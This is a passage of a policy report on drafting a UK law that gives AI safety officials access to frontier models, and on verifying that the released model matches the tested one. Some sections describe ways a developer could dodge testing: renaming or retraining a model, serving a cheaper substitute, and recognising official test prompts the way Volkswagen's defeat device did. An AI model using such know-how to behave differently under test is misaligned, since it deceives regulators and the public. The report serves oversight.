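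Judges make these police orders in investigations into terrorism or threats to national security. An official who sends a notice about a lawful product has less justification for such broad coverage, so an access notice Act would need its own limits, including an end date. But 28 days would be too short. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally 42 days before announcing it, so a 28-day order made on the first day of internal use would have expired two weeks before the announcement.

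A new Act could use words like these, with twelve months as an illustrative period: "A notice may cover a version of a model that does not yet exist, if the Secretary of State reasonably expects the recipient to create it within twelve months." The Act would also need to require the developer to tell AISI when such a version exists, and to set a period for giving access that starts on the day the developer tells AISI. If officials want a helpful-only version that the developer had no plans to build, the Act has to provide for that separately, because a duty to hand over whatever the developer makes would not require it to make anything.

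### Four possible descriptions

The narrowest option is a named checkpoint, such as the one the developer saved on a stated date under a stated label. The developer would know exactly which file to provide, but officials would find it harder to name the checkpoint because they can learn its label only from the developer. The notice would also stop matching the developer's plans as soon as training continued, as it evidently did between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. A developer that wanted to avoid the notice could train the model for a few more minutes and release the result, which would behave almost identically but would be a different file with a different hash. Naming a checkpoint also doesn't specify which safeguards should be in place. It is therefore better suited to recording what officials tested than to choosing it in advance.

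Adding the configuration brings the description closer to what customers use. A notice could cover the stated weights and the filters, standing instructions, tools and computing budget that the developer offers the public. Such a notice would have suited the safeguards test on GPT-5.5, where AISI could not check the final configuration. But developers revise filters and instructions often, so a notice that fixed every detail could be out of date before testing finished. A developer acting in bad faith could also change one sentence of the instructions and call the result a new system. The word "configuration" is too vague on its own, since it could include limits on how fast a customer can send requests, or the rules for banning accounts. The notice should list the parts that matter and ask for the settings in use on the day testing starts.

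A model family is much harder to leave, because further training, new filters and a new name don't change which initial training run a version came from. A developer leaves the family in the ordinary course of business whenever it trains a new generation from scratch. Doing so just to avoid a notice would be very expensive, although training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs is a cheaper way to leave. The developer can tell from its own records which models belong to the family, but not which of them it must hand over. Read literally, the notice would require every saved checkpoint, including hundreds that no one will ever use, and officials would have repeated the planning authority's mistake with the dead caravans. AISI could not test them all anyway. A family works better for defining which new versions a developer must report than for defining what officials test.

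The last option is a functional description, such as "the model the developer intends to release next". Officials could write it without knowing any names, it can cover a model that doesn't exist yet, and a change of name has no effect on it. Each of its main words causes trouble, however:

- "Release" might mean sale to the general public. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to partner organisations, so on that reading a notice would never have covered it.
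- "Next" might pick out a small, cheap model that happens to launch a week before the important one.
- "Intends" depends on a decision that a company can postpone until the evening before launch, or record in vague terms.

A developer might have two candidate versions and, quite innocently, not have decided between them. Officials outside the company could not check what it intended, and a tribunal might then say, as in RD Utilities, that nobody could know whether the developer had complied.

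It is easier to prove that a developer launched a model than that it intended to. The notice could cover any model that the developer plans to make available to anyone outside the company before a stated date, and require access a stated time before the first outsider gets it. The developer would then breach the notice by launching without having given access, whatever its managers had decided. Ofcom can already require a company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that it complies with a notice. A similar rule here would give officials one person to ask about the company's plans.

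### Four hard cases

The table applies each description to cases that developers have already produced or easily could.

| Case | Named checkpoint | Weights plus configuration | Model family | Next intended release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Covers both but leaves the safeguards open | Separates them if the notice lists the safeguards | Covers both, and the helpful-only version | Unclear, because both launched together |
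| Requests passed to an older model | Misses the older model | Covers it if the notice mentions such transfers | Misses it if it came from another initial run | Unclear whether "the model" includes it |
| Small model trained on a larger one's outputs | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it if it is the next release |
| Same model under a new name | Covers it if the weights are the same | Covers it if the settings are also the same | Covers it | Covers it |

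The names Fable and Mythos identify a system less clearly than they first appear to. Anthropic launched version 5 of both in June 2026 and said that Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted "in some areas". It also planned to give some biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. One passage of the announcement calls this version Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and another calls it Mythos 5. Both passages evidently describe the same arrangement, but a notice for "Mythos 5" might or might not have covered it.

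The name Mythos 5.1 still covers several configurations, for groups of customers that differ widely in size and in how closely Anthropic has vetted them. In its system card, Anthropic explains that vetted users get the model with relaxed safeguards for the life sciences through one programme, and will get relaxed cyber safeguards through another. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and is open to every customer on the company's Enterprise plan. The notice should therefore state which safeguards are on or off in each area, and use the product name only as a label.

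Transfers of requests to an older model appear rare in everyday use but are common in official testing. Anthropic reported that more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no transfer to Claude Opus 4.8, but the filters that trigger transfers cover cyber security, biology and chemistry, the subjects government testers ask about most. The company also ran some of its own cyber tests with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests instead of passing them on. Fable made no progress on the tasks in that mode, but customers normally get an answer from Opus 4.8, so the published result describes a different configuration from the one they use. Officials may well want both the product as customers get it and the main model answering everything itself, and the notice has to specify each one expressly.

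Three of the four descriptions do not cover a model trained on another model's outputs, a method developers call distillation. The developer has a large model answer many questions and trains a small model to imitate the answers. The small model has its own weights and may have had its own initial training run, so it does not descend from the large one in the sense that defines a family, but it can still inherit much of the large model's skill. Anthropic routes suspected distillation attempts on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 because copying could spread near-frontier abilities to models without proper safeguards.

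Extending the family to any model that the developer trained on another member's outputs would cover too much. Developers often train on synthetic data from other models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1, so most of a company's models might end up in one family. Limiting the rule to models trained "substantially" on such outputs would invite argument about what the word means. It is probably better to let the functional description cover the small model when the developer plans to release it, and to ask the developer then whether it trained the model to imitate a larger one.

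A renamed model is the easiest of the four cases to cover, provided the notice does not depend on the name. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the CMA describe a company's digital activity by its nature, brand names, or both, and an access notice could do the same. The wording "the model sold as Fable 5.1, and the same model under any other name" would be clear enough. The reverse case, new weights under an old name, is more dangerous, as GPT-4o showed. A notice that identified a model only by its brand would not reveal the change.

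Similar names can also mislead. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "Mythos-class" models. The label appears to refer to their level of ability, so a drafter can't infer from it that they all came from the same initial training run. Partner organisations that moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could not have told from the names whether Mythos 5 was a retrained version of the old model or a new one.

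### Combining the descriptions

The notice could combine several descriptions, since no single one handles all of these cases. It could start with a functional description that covers any model above a stated size that the developer plans to make available outside the company before a stated date. When a release candidate exists, the developer would report it, name the checkpoint and list the configuration, and officials would test that version. The developer's duty to report later versions would cover only those in the same model family. This follows the order in the police powers, where the recipient first notifies an officer and then produces the material.

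Officials would need to know little at the start, and the developer would know what to do at each stage. The weakness is that the developer chooses which version to report, so it might report an early candidate and release a later one, either in good faith or deliberately. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires anyone who answers an information notice to ensure that their answer is accurate "in all material respects". An access notice Act should impose the same duty and require the developer to correct its report when the candidate changes. Otherwise, a report that was accurate when submitted could be useless by launch.

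A developer might object that this combines two notices in one and gives officials open-ended control over its plans. The objection has some merit if the first stage covers every model a company makes. It is weaker if there is a size threshold and an end date, because the developer then only has to report a model it was about to launch anyway, and most of its experiments would never be covered.

### Ready-made definitions from Brussels and California

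The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models contain a usable definition of a family. Under the guidelines, a model begins at the start of its large pretraining run and includes all later development by the same provider or on its behalf, before or after the model goes on the market. A developer therefore can't escape its existing duties by training a model further and declaring it new. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 would count as one model if they came from the same initial run and as two if Anthropic started again, but the public can't tell which happened.

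California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, addresses the different problem of whether a model is large enough to regulate. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the initial run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model even though the pretrained one was not.

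A UK Act could use both definitions. The Californian count would decide which models are large enough for a notice, and would stop a developer from staying under the threshold by moving work from pretraining to post-training. The European idea would then group a covered model with all its later versions. Neither definition specifies which version a developer must hand over, so the notice still has to specify it.

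Both also have gaps. A distilled model could fall below the Californian threshold, because the computing used to train the larger model probably does not count towards the smaller one's total. The European concept requires the same provider to do or commission the later work, but large developers operate through several companies. For example, the legal provider of Anthropic's models in the European Economic Area is an Irish company. A UK definition should include work by any company in the developer's group, so that moving a checkpoint from one subsidiary to another does not start a new family. Similarly, section 165 already lets financial regulators send demands to other members of a regulated firm's group.

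Borrowing these definitions would also spare developers some work. Anthropic says that a single compliance framework covers its obligations under the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, so it presumably already keeps records that fit both. A new UK definition of a model would require another set of records and could lead to more legal disputes about what it covers. The UK would have to accept that the EU or California might later change its own definition, and should copy the words into UK law instead of referring to the foreign text.

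### What belongs in the Act, in regulations and in the notice

Definitions in an Act get the fullest debate in Parliament and are the hardest to change, which suits the concepts that determine how far the power reaches: what a model and a version are, what belongs to a family, what counts as configuration, and whether a notice can cover something the developer has not yet made. If the Act leaves any of these out, officials cannot use a notice to supply it, because they have only the powers that Parliament gives them.

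A threshold of 10^26 operations may become far too low as chips improve, or too high if developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. A new Act would take too long to correct it, whereas ministers can change regulations much faster. But if an Act leaves its main definitions to later regulations, as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would, developers cannot plan because they do not know the scope of their duties. An access notice Act could avoid this by putting the counting method in the Act and only the figure in regulations.

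The notice should set out the details specific to a particular model: the product name if there is one, the end date, which safeguards should be on or off, the tools, and whether officials want the older model that answers some of the requests. Only the people writing the notice will know what they are trying to find out, and a general list in regulations would soon be wrong for some products.

The Court of Appeal judgment gives a reason to keep the Act's list of required notice contents short, even if a longer list is meant to protect developers. Upjohn treated a notice that left out something the statute required as a nullity, whatever its other merits. If the Act required officials to state the checkpoint's identifier, and the developer had not told them what it was, the developer could ignore the notice. Ofcom's formula, "specify or describe", avoids this because officials can describe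 the release candidate at the start and leave the developer to supply its identifier.

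## Recording the tested version and checking that the same one is released

Officials need a record of the tested version exact enough to settle a later dispute over whether the same version was released. They can make such a record while they still have access, because the developer can show them the files and settings. After release, they usually have only the product name and the model's answers, as any customer does.

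### Why a name proves little

Programmers send requests to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), using a label such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" to specify the model. The company running the service chooses which weights to run and can change them while keeping the label. On 29 January 2026 Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. Together AI listed the switch in its public changelog, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected it from outside the company. They monitored 53 endpoints (each one model served by one company) and found lasting changes at eight of them in 23 days.

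In an earlier, longer study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the companies what had happened. Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

These counts probably overstate how often developers swap models under a fixed label. The tests cannot distinguish new weights from new chips or serving software, and 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, which many companies host using different setups. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. But a developer can be mistaken about its own service. In 2025, bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and the company took weeks to notice.

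### What a hash can prove

A hash identifies the file itself, whatever the developer calls it. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same result. These are the first eight characters for three very small files:

| Contents of the file | Start of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba |
| Hello | 185f8db3 |
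| hello world | b94d27b9 |

Officials can treat two files with the same full SHA-256 hash as identical, because nobody has published two different files that share one. Different hashes show only that the files differ, not how much. Changing one capital letter altered the hash as thoroughly as adding a word did. Likewise, a model trained for five more minutes and a model trained from scratch would both have hashes that look unrelated to the original model's hash.

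Changing the file format also changes the hash, even if every weight keeps the same value. For example, a computer stores a weight of 0.5 as the bytes 3F000000 in a 32-bit format and as 3800 in a common 16-bit format. Splitting one large file into two has a similar effect. Some conversions also change the weights themselves. A weight of 0.1 becomes roughly 0.09998 in that 16-bit format, and developers often go down to eight or four bits to make a model cheaper to run. This reduction, called quantisation, can slightly alter the model's answers.

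A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions, not proof that the developer swapped the model. The developer could answer by supplying the conversion program and the hashes from before and after the conversion. Officials could then watch the developer rerun the program on the original files and check whether the output matches the second hash.

### Building the record

The weights of a frontier model fill many files, so the record starts with a hash of each one. The developer lists every file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

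A drafter can use an existing format. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced free software for this in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). It handles models of any type and size. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which runs the project, one signature covers the whole list and sits in a separate file, so the developer does not have to repackage the weights. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that by July 2025 the foundation and Google had built the format into two large sites for downloading models, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. But these sites distribute files, and a developer that only sells access to a hosted model has had less reason to sign anything.

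A signature also doesn't show that the signed files produced the answers officials saw. A developer could sign the manifest of one model and connect the testers to another. AISI staff should compute the hashes themselves on the machines that run the model for their tests, or watch the developer do it there.

The OpenSSF format has a section for custom notes that could hold the settings, but the foundation says support for it is still to come. It is simpler to save the settings as ordinary files and list those in a manifest too.

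| Part of the configuration | What to save |
|---|---|
| System instructions | The full text, for each product that officials test |
| Filters | Version, hash of the filter's own weights, thresholds, and which model answers when a filter fires |
| Tools | Each tool, its description and what the model may do with it |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits used for the weights and for the model's working memory |
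| Sampling | The settings for randomness and for discouraging repetition |
| Computing budget | Effort setting, token limit, time limit and number of attempts |

People often forget to record precision and sampling settings. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) includes both in its specification of a model run, along with the random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. The record will still have gaps. For example, if the model can search the web, a saved list of its tools does not preserve what the searches returned during testing.

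It is best to record the weights and the settings in separate manifests, so that updating a filter does not invalidate the record of the weights.

### Software numbers in vehicle approval

Carmakers had a similar problem when they began updating cars after sale. A regulator approves a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and a later update might change what the regulator approved. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), addresses this with the RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN. The manufacturer assigns this identifier to the software that matters for approval under another UN regulation, whose number replaces the X.

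Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, gives an example under Regulation 79, which covers steering. The manufacturer obtains an extended approval for software numbered R79SWIN 0024 and tells the authorities that cars already on the road may receive it. An inspector can then check at a periodic test whether a car's software is authorised. An update to the music player would not change the steering number. According to a glossary by the software company itemis, the manufacturer must still be able to show which software versions each number covers, and must assess every update for its effect on the approval.

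An RXSWIN therefore changes much less often than a hash, which changes with any edit, but regulators must depend on the manufacturer's judgement of what is relevant. That judgement is manageable for a car because engineers can separate the steering code from the music player, which they can't do with a model's weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that training a small Llama model further on computer code also changed how it continued Wikipedia passages. An AI version of the number would work for filters and tools, where the developer could judge which changes are relevant, but any new weights should change it. Officials could use the number in correspondence and keep the hashes as evidence.

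In February 2026 the carmakers' international body, OICA, doubted the value of writing the number into every UN regulation because the regulations might end up referring to each other in a circle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). An access notice Act could avoid this by defining its identifier once.

### Comparing answers from the two versions

Officials who cannot see the released files, and so cannot check their hash, can save answers from the tested version while they have access, then put the same prompts to the released version and compare. The answers need not be identical even if the version is the same, because models generate text partly at random. Even with the randomness off, small differences in arithmetic between runs can change the text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times to the same Qwen model, produced 80 different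 outputs.

Officials therefore have to compare two sets of answers statistically. The test that Gao and colleagues recommend lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. It then calculates:

distance = average matches within the tested set + average matches within the released set − 2 × average matches between the sets

Suppose the tested version answers a prompt once with "the cat sat" and once with "the cat ran", and the released version answers it with "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two answers from each version match in two word positions. Answers from different versions match in one position or none, with an average of 0.5. The distance between the versions is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. For two identical models, the distance would average zero.

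To find out whether 3 is surprisingly large, the test repeatedly splits all the answers at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, with distances of 3, 0 and −3. The real grouping gives the largest distance, but a random split would do that one time in three, so four answers are too few to tell.

In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 250 answers from each version, an average of ten to each of 25 prompts. Every prompt was a fragment of Wikipedia in one of five languages, which the model continued for up to 50 tokens. With the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark in the text, 77.4 per cent of the time. It was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, which is probably one of the least important changes. It detected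 further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. In a harder variant that compared characters instead of tokens, it nearly always distinguished unrelated models but missed a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 a quarter of the time.

They then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models, with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They ran Meta's weights themselves to get the reference answers, but earlier answers from the same API can also serve as the reference, so AISI could use answers it had saved and would not need the weights.

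The error rates matter more when officials repeat the test. A weekly check with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag an unchanged model two or three times a year. If officials contacted the developer only when a second test also failed, they would expect about one false alarm in eight years. A pair of tests would catch a typical alteration only 60 per cent of the time in any one week, but the chance of missing it four weeks in a row would be under 3 per cent. These figures hold only if the tests are independent, so officials should save many thousands of answers during access and use a fresh batch for each test.

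A more serious gap is that a sample of answers can miss rare behaviour. If a released model did something dangerous in one in every 1,000 answers, a set of 250 answers would have a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one example. If the behaviour appeared only after a particular phrase, prompts without that phrase would not reveal it.

The test would also miss a weakened filter, because continuing a Wikipedia article doesn't trigger one. Officials need a separate set of prompts that the filters should block, along with some borderline but harmless ones, and can compare how many each version blocks. If the tested version blocked 95 of 100 dangerous requests and the released one blocked 85, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is good reason to look further. This check could reveal that a developer had loosened its filters after testing, but it could not show that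 new filters resist a determined attacker, which was the open question about GPT-5.5. Officials would also need the developer to agree not to suspend accounts that send dangerous requests, and that may tell the developer which accounts belong to officials.

### Finding small or partial changes

A company could also serve the tested model most of the time and a cheaper one for the rest. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from an 8-bit version of a model with answers from the original. When the 8-bit version supplied 20 per cent of the answers, the test from *Model Equality Testing* detected the substitution no more often than it would raise a false alarm on the original model. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about half the time on quantised models, no better than guessing. The researchers also point out that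 a company could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Newer methods do better by looking for more specific traces:

- **Tied words.** Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts where two tokens tie as the model's first choice. With randomness at its minimum, an unchanged model keeps producing both, but after even slight retraining one of them usually wins every time. Their 2025 method reads the token probabilities directly where a company returns them.
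- **Random strings.** Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random digits or coin flips. Models are bad at this in characteristic ways, which lets the tester estimate what share of answers came from a substitute.
- **Unusual answers.** *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, runs the claimed model over each answer and measures how surprising the text is. It first adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, then counts those that remain very surprising.
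- **A shared seed.** Karvonen and colleagues have the company disclose its random seed, so that a checker with a copy of the model can repeat the run. Over 98 per cent of tokens then match.

| Method | What the checker needs | Reported result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied words | Answers only | Hourly checks for about $2 a year | Found no usable prompts at 22% of endpoints |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the company | Hourly checks for $0.14 a year | Only 23% of endpoints returned them |
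| Random strings | Answers, and a trusted copy of the service to compare | Caught 30% substitution 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms | Also flags differences in precision and chip software |
| Unusual answers | The weights, and 200 answers | Caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases | Can miss an earlier release of the same model |
| Shared seed | The weights and the seed | Identified 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens | Needs the company's cooperation |

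The gap for unusual answers matters more than its place in the table suggests, because an AI developer's most likely substitute is a close relative of the tested model. *API-TAIL* was very good at detecting models from other families. But when the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings, the method never detected it with 10 per cent of answers replaced, and detected it only 7 per cent of the time with 25 per cent replaced. *API-TAIL* did not test replacing every answer, which should be easier to detect and is what would normally happen if a developer released a different checkpoint.

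Sensitive methods can flag a difference even when the model is the same. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of companies serving the same model and found detectable differences in 14, which they attributed to precision and chip software. If any of these tests flags a difference, officials should ask for the current manifest before they accuse anyone.

AISI could use tied words and saved answers without access to the weights. For methods that need the weights, the developer could run the check on its own machines while officials watched. Closed models that hide their reasoning are harder to test from outside because the checker sees less of what the model wrote. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) works around this by testing the reasoning summaries that companies return.

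### Hardware that attests which weights are running

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a statement of what it has loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use these statements to link a test result to the model's later answers. The developer loads encrypted weights into the sealed area, and the auditor loads encrypted tests. The hardware runs the tests and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the weights and the test code. When a customer later uses the model inside such hardware, each answer comes with a signed statement that the same weights produced it.

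The design also handles format conversions. The hardware can quantise the model itself and sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one, so nobody has to take the developer's word that the two files are versions of one model. Because the hash covers every weight, attestation also covers rare behaviour. If the weights, settings and software are all the same, the released model will respond to a strange phrase as the tested one would.

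The overhead depends heavily on the hardware. The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without the protection. Cai and colleagues used an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip with the protection built in, and total output fell by about 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and 15 per cent with one. Their model was also small and ran on a single chip, whereas a frontier model runs across many.

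Commercial services lag behind the research. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed Amazon's, Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's services in September 2026 and found that none provided a certificate tying each complete answer to the weights behind it. He classed this among problems needing roughly five to ten years of research, and judged that no method he reviewed was adequate against a state that ran the service itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that secure hardware on AI chips needs more research before regulators can rely on it. Mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given answer would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 41 days for 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights.

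Attestation covers only what runs inside the sealed area. A filter on another machine could change without affecting the certificate, unless the developer put it inside too. If a filter sent a request to an older model, as Anthropic's do for some requests to Fable 5.1, the answer would arrive with a different certificate or none, which would at least make the transfer visible. Officials also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have published several attacks on this kind of hardware.

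### Specially prepared samples

Product regulators have long known that a manufacturer can submit a carefully built example, which engineers call a golden sample, for approval and then sell something worse. Meta's entry of an experimental Llama 4 model in a public ranking had a similar effect, whatever the company intended. Even a perfect manifest proves only which version officials tested, so the developer can still release a different one.

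Vehicle rules address this through "conformity of production". Before approving a vehicle type, the authority checks that the manufacturer has controls to make later vehicles match the approved one. It can then inspect those controls, test vehicles from the production line, and withdraw the approval if the vehicles don't match. The duty extends to software. *What is R156?*, by Haldex, which makes brakes for lorries and trailers, explains that manufacturers must document every update and give authorities evidence for approval, market surveillance, recalls and periodic inspections.

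Officials could buy access through an ordinary account, on a day the developer doesn't know in advance, which is the AI equivalent of taking a car from the production line. They could also inspect how the developer moves a model from testing to release, including who can replace the weights and whether the system logs each replacement. If the tested and released versions differed, there would be no approval to withdraw, because an access notice doesn't grant one. The Act would need another consequence, such as a penalty for a false manifest.

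Checking that the tested and released versions match will not reveal a model that behaves differently when it is tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The cars on sale had the same software as the cars in the laboratory, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Researchers exposed it by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI company could do much the same by recognising official test prompts, so AISI should keep its prompts secret, replace them regularly, and make them look like ordinary use.

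### Secrecy and cost

A hash by itself reveals very little of what developers may want to protect as trade secrets, because nobody can reconstruct a file of weights from 64 characters. However, people can use a hash to confirm a guess about what was hashed. Someone selling stolen weights could use a published hash to prove that the weights were genuine, and anyone could tell from matching hashes that two products share one model. A short settings file is easier to guess, because a rival could hash every plausible combination of precision and token limit until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

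The manifest reveals more than the hashes in it, because its file names and the number of filters show something about how the developer built the system. The developer could keep the manifest and give AISI only a hash of it. If a dispute arose later, the developer would produce the manifest, and officials could check that it matched the hash they had held since the test. The developer would still have to disclose the parts officials need during testing, such as which model answers when a filter is triggered, so the Act should protect those as confidential.

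Companies may be more worried about theft of the weights, but none of the checks described here requires AISI to hold them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that secure hardware could go further, hiding the model from the regulator and the tests from whoever operates the machine.

Cost is a weak objection to hashes and saved answers. At one gigabyte a second, a computer can hash a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes. Generating 250 answers of 50 tokens each would cost about 63 cents at $50 per million tokens, although hidden reasoning could multiply that many times. Staff time is the larger expense, because developers have to explain mismatches and officials have to investigate them. A developer that produces its manifests automatically with each release would save much of this time.

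The objection is much stronger for secure hardware. If a notice required it today, developers would have to rebuild their services around a product that the main providers don't yet sell. A more reasonable notice would require signed manifests and let a developer offer attestation in place of some of the repeated checks.

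## When to test, and how to reach stronger internal versions

A notice has to set a time for testing, and every choice has a drawback. If officials test an early checkpoint, the developer has time to fix what they find, but the model may gain abilities before launch, as Mythos Preview apparently did between the two checkpoints that AISI tested. If officials wait for the release candidate, they test what customers will get, but the developer has little time to act on the results. A developer can adjust a filter in days, but changing how the model behaves takes longer because it requires more training, which produces new weights that officials have not tested.

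Tying the test to a release creates a further problem, because a developer may never release its strongest model.

### What fits into 30 days

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. AISI moves up a tier when the quicker tests produce concerning or surprising results.

| Tier | What AISI does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and a report |
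| 2, standard | Work by hand to draw out the model's abilities, new methods of attack, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| 3, elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people do a task | Several weeks |

Suppose a notice gives AISI 30 days with the release candidate, and the "several weeks" for Tier 3 means three. Running Tiers 1 and 2 one after the other would take 14 to 28 days, leaving the developer two to 16 days for repairs. Adding Tier 3 would bring the total to at least 35 days. AISI could save time by starting Tier 2 when the automated scores arrive instead of waiting for the Tier 1 report. With three days for those scores, seven for Tier 2 and 21 for Tier 3, it would finish on day 31, one day over the limit.

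So 30 days is enough if the model turns out to be unremarkable but too short if it alarms the testers. AISI could avoid this problem by starting Tier 3 on the first day in any subject where the developer's previous model had caused concern. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability on OpenAI's own scale. Officials testing a successor would learn little by spending a week confirming that it was good at hacking. If they started Tier 3 immediately, they would finish on day 21 and leave nine days for repairs. However, AISI would have to commit its scarcest experts before it knew whether the new model justified using them.

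AISI published these durations before it changed its name in February 2025, and called the tiers a pilot and a work in progress. Models now attempt much longer tasks, which slows testing, but AISI has presumably automated more of the work, which speeds it up. Ministers should therefore set the length of the window in regulations, where they can correct it, and should ask AISI for current estimates first.

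### One test, two tests or continuous access

The simplest schedule is a single test of the release candidate. Its results apply directly to the product, and officials need only one period of access. But the developer can't change the model for a month, and Anthropic had three months or less between Fable 5.1's training data cutoff and its release. If officials find a fault on day 20 and the developer retrains the model to remove it, the release candidate is no longer the version they tested. The notice can then restart the month, which discourages the developer from fixing faults, or let the developer launch a version that AISI has not examined.

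Under a second schedule, officials run the full tests on an early checkpoint and then repeat some of them on the release candidate. Starting eight weeks before launch, AISI could finish all three tiers in five weeks at its fastest published pace. The developer would then have a week for repairs, and AISI could repeat Tier 1 in the last two weeks, the only period when the developer would have to freeze the model. For Fable 5.1, launched on 1 September, the first stage would have started on 7 July, soon after the latest date in the model's training data. A complete pretrained model may not have existed by then, so eight weeks is probably close to the longest lead a notice could require for a quick update.

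The repeat has to be short, so officials should drop subjects rather than make fewer attempts at each task. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint completed one simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would have a 34 per cent chance of failing three attempts in a row, but only a 3 per cent chance of failing ten. Officials should keep the subjects where the early checkpoint came closest to a worrying result, with the full number of attempts at each task.

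Even a careful repeat may miss something. AISI says it is an open question how far results from one tier can stand in for those from a higher one, and mentions false negatives as one way this could fail. Automated tests on the release candidate would miss a new ability that only experts working by hand could draw out. The notice could allow for this by giving AISI another two weeks whenever a score in the repeat rises by more than a stated margin.

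The third schedule is rolling access, where officials test checkpoints throughout training. AISI called testing at intervals across a model's whole life "a more sophisticated approach" than testing only around release. Officials would see abilities emerge and would already know the model when the release candidate arrived. Unlike under the other two schedules, they would also see versions the developer never planned to sell.

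Testing models during training would take far more work, however. If five developers each had one model in training all year, and AISI ran a Tier 1 test on each every month, that would be 60 tests a year. By comparison, AISI tested over 30 models between November 2023 and April 2026, or about 12 a year. Tests on checkpoints without post-training would also be hard to interpret. Officials could fine-tune an early checkpoint to estimate what it will be able to do later, and AISI already lists fine-tuning among its methods, but this requires deeper access and more time.

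The two-stage schedule is the best default because it gives the developer time to fix problems and still produces results on the version customers will use. Rolling access is better suited to agreements with one or two developers, particularly if the government carries out the Prime Minister's idea of putting independent experts inside the companies.

### Why officials need two versions

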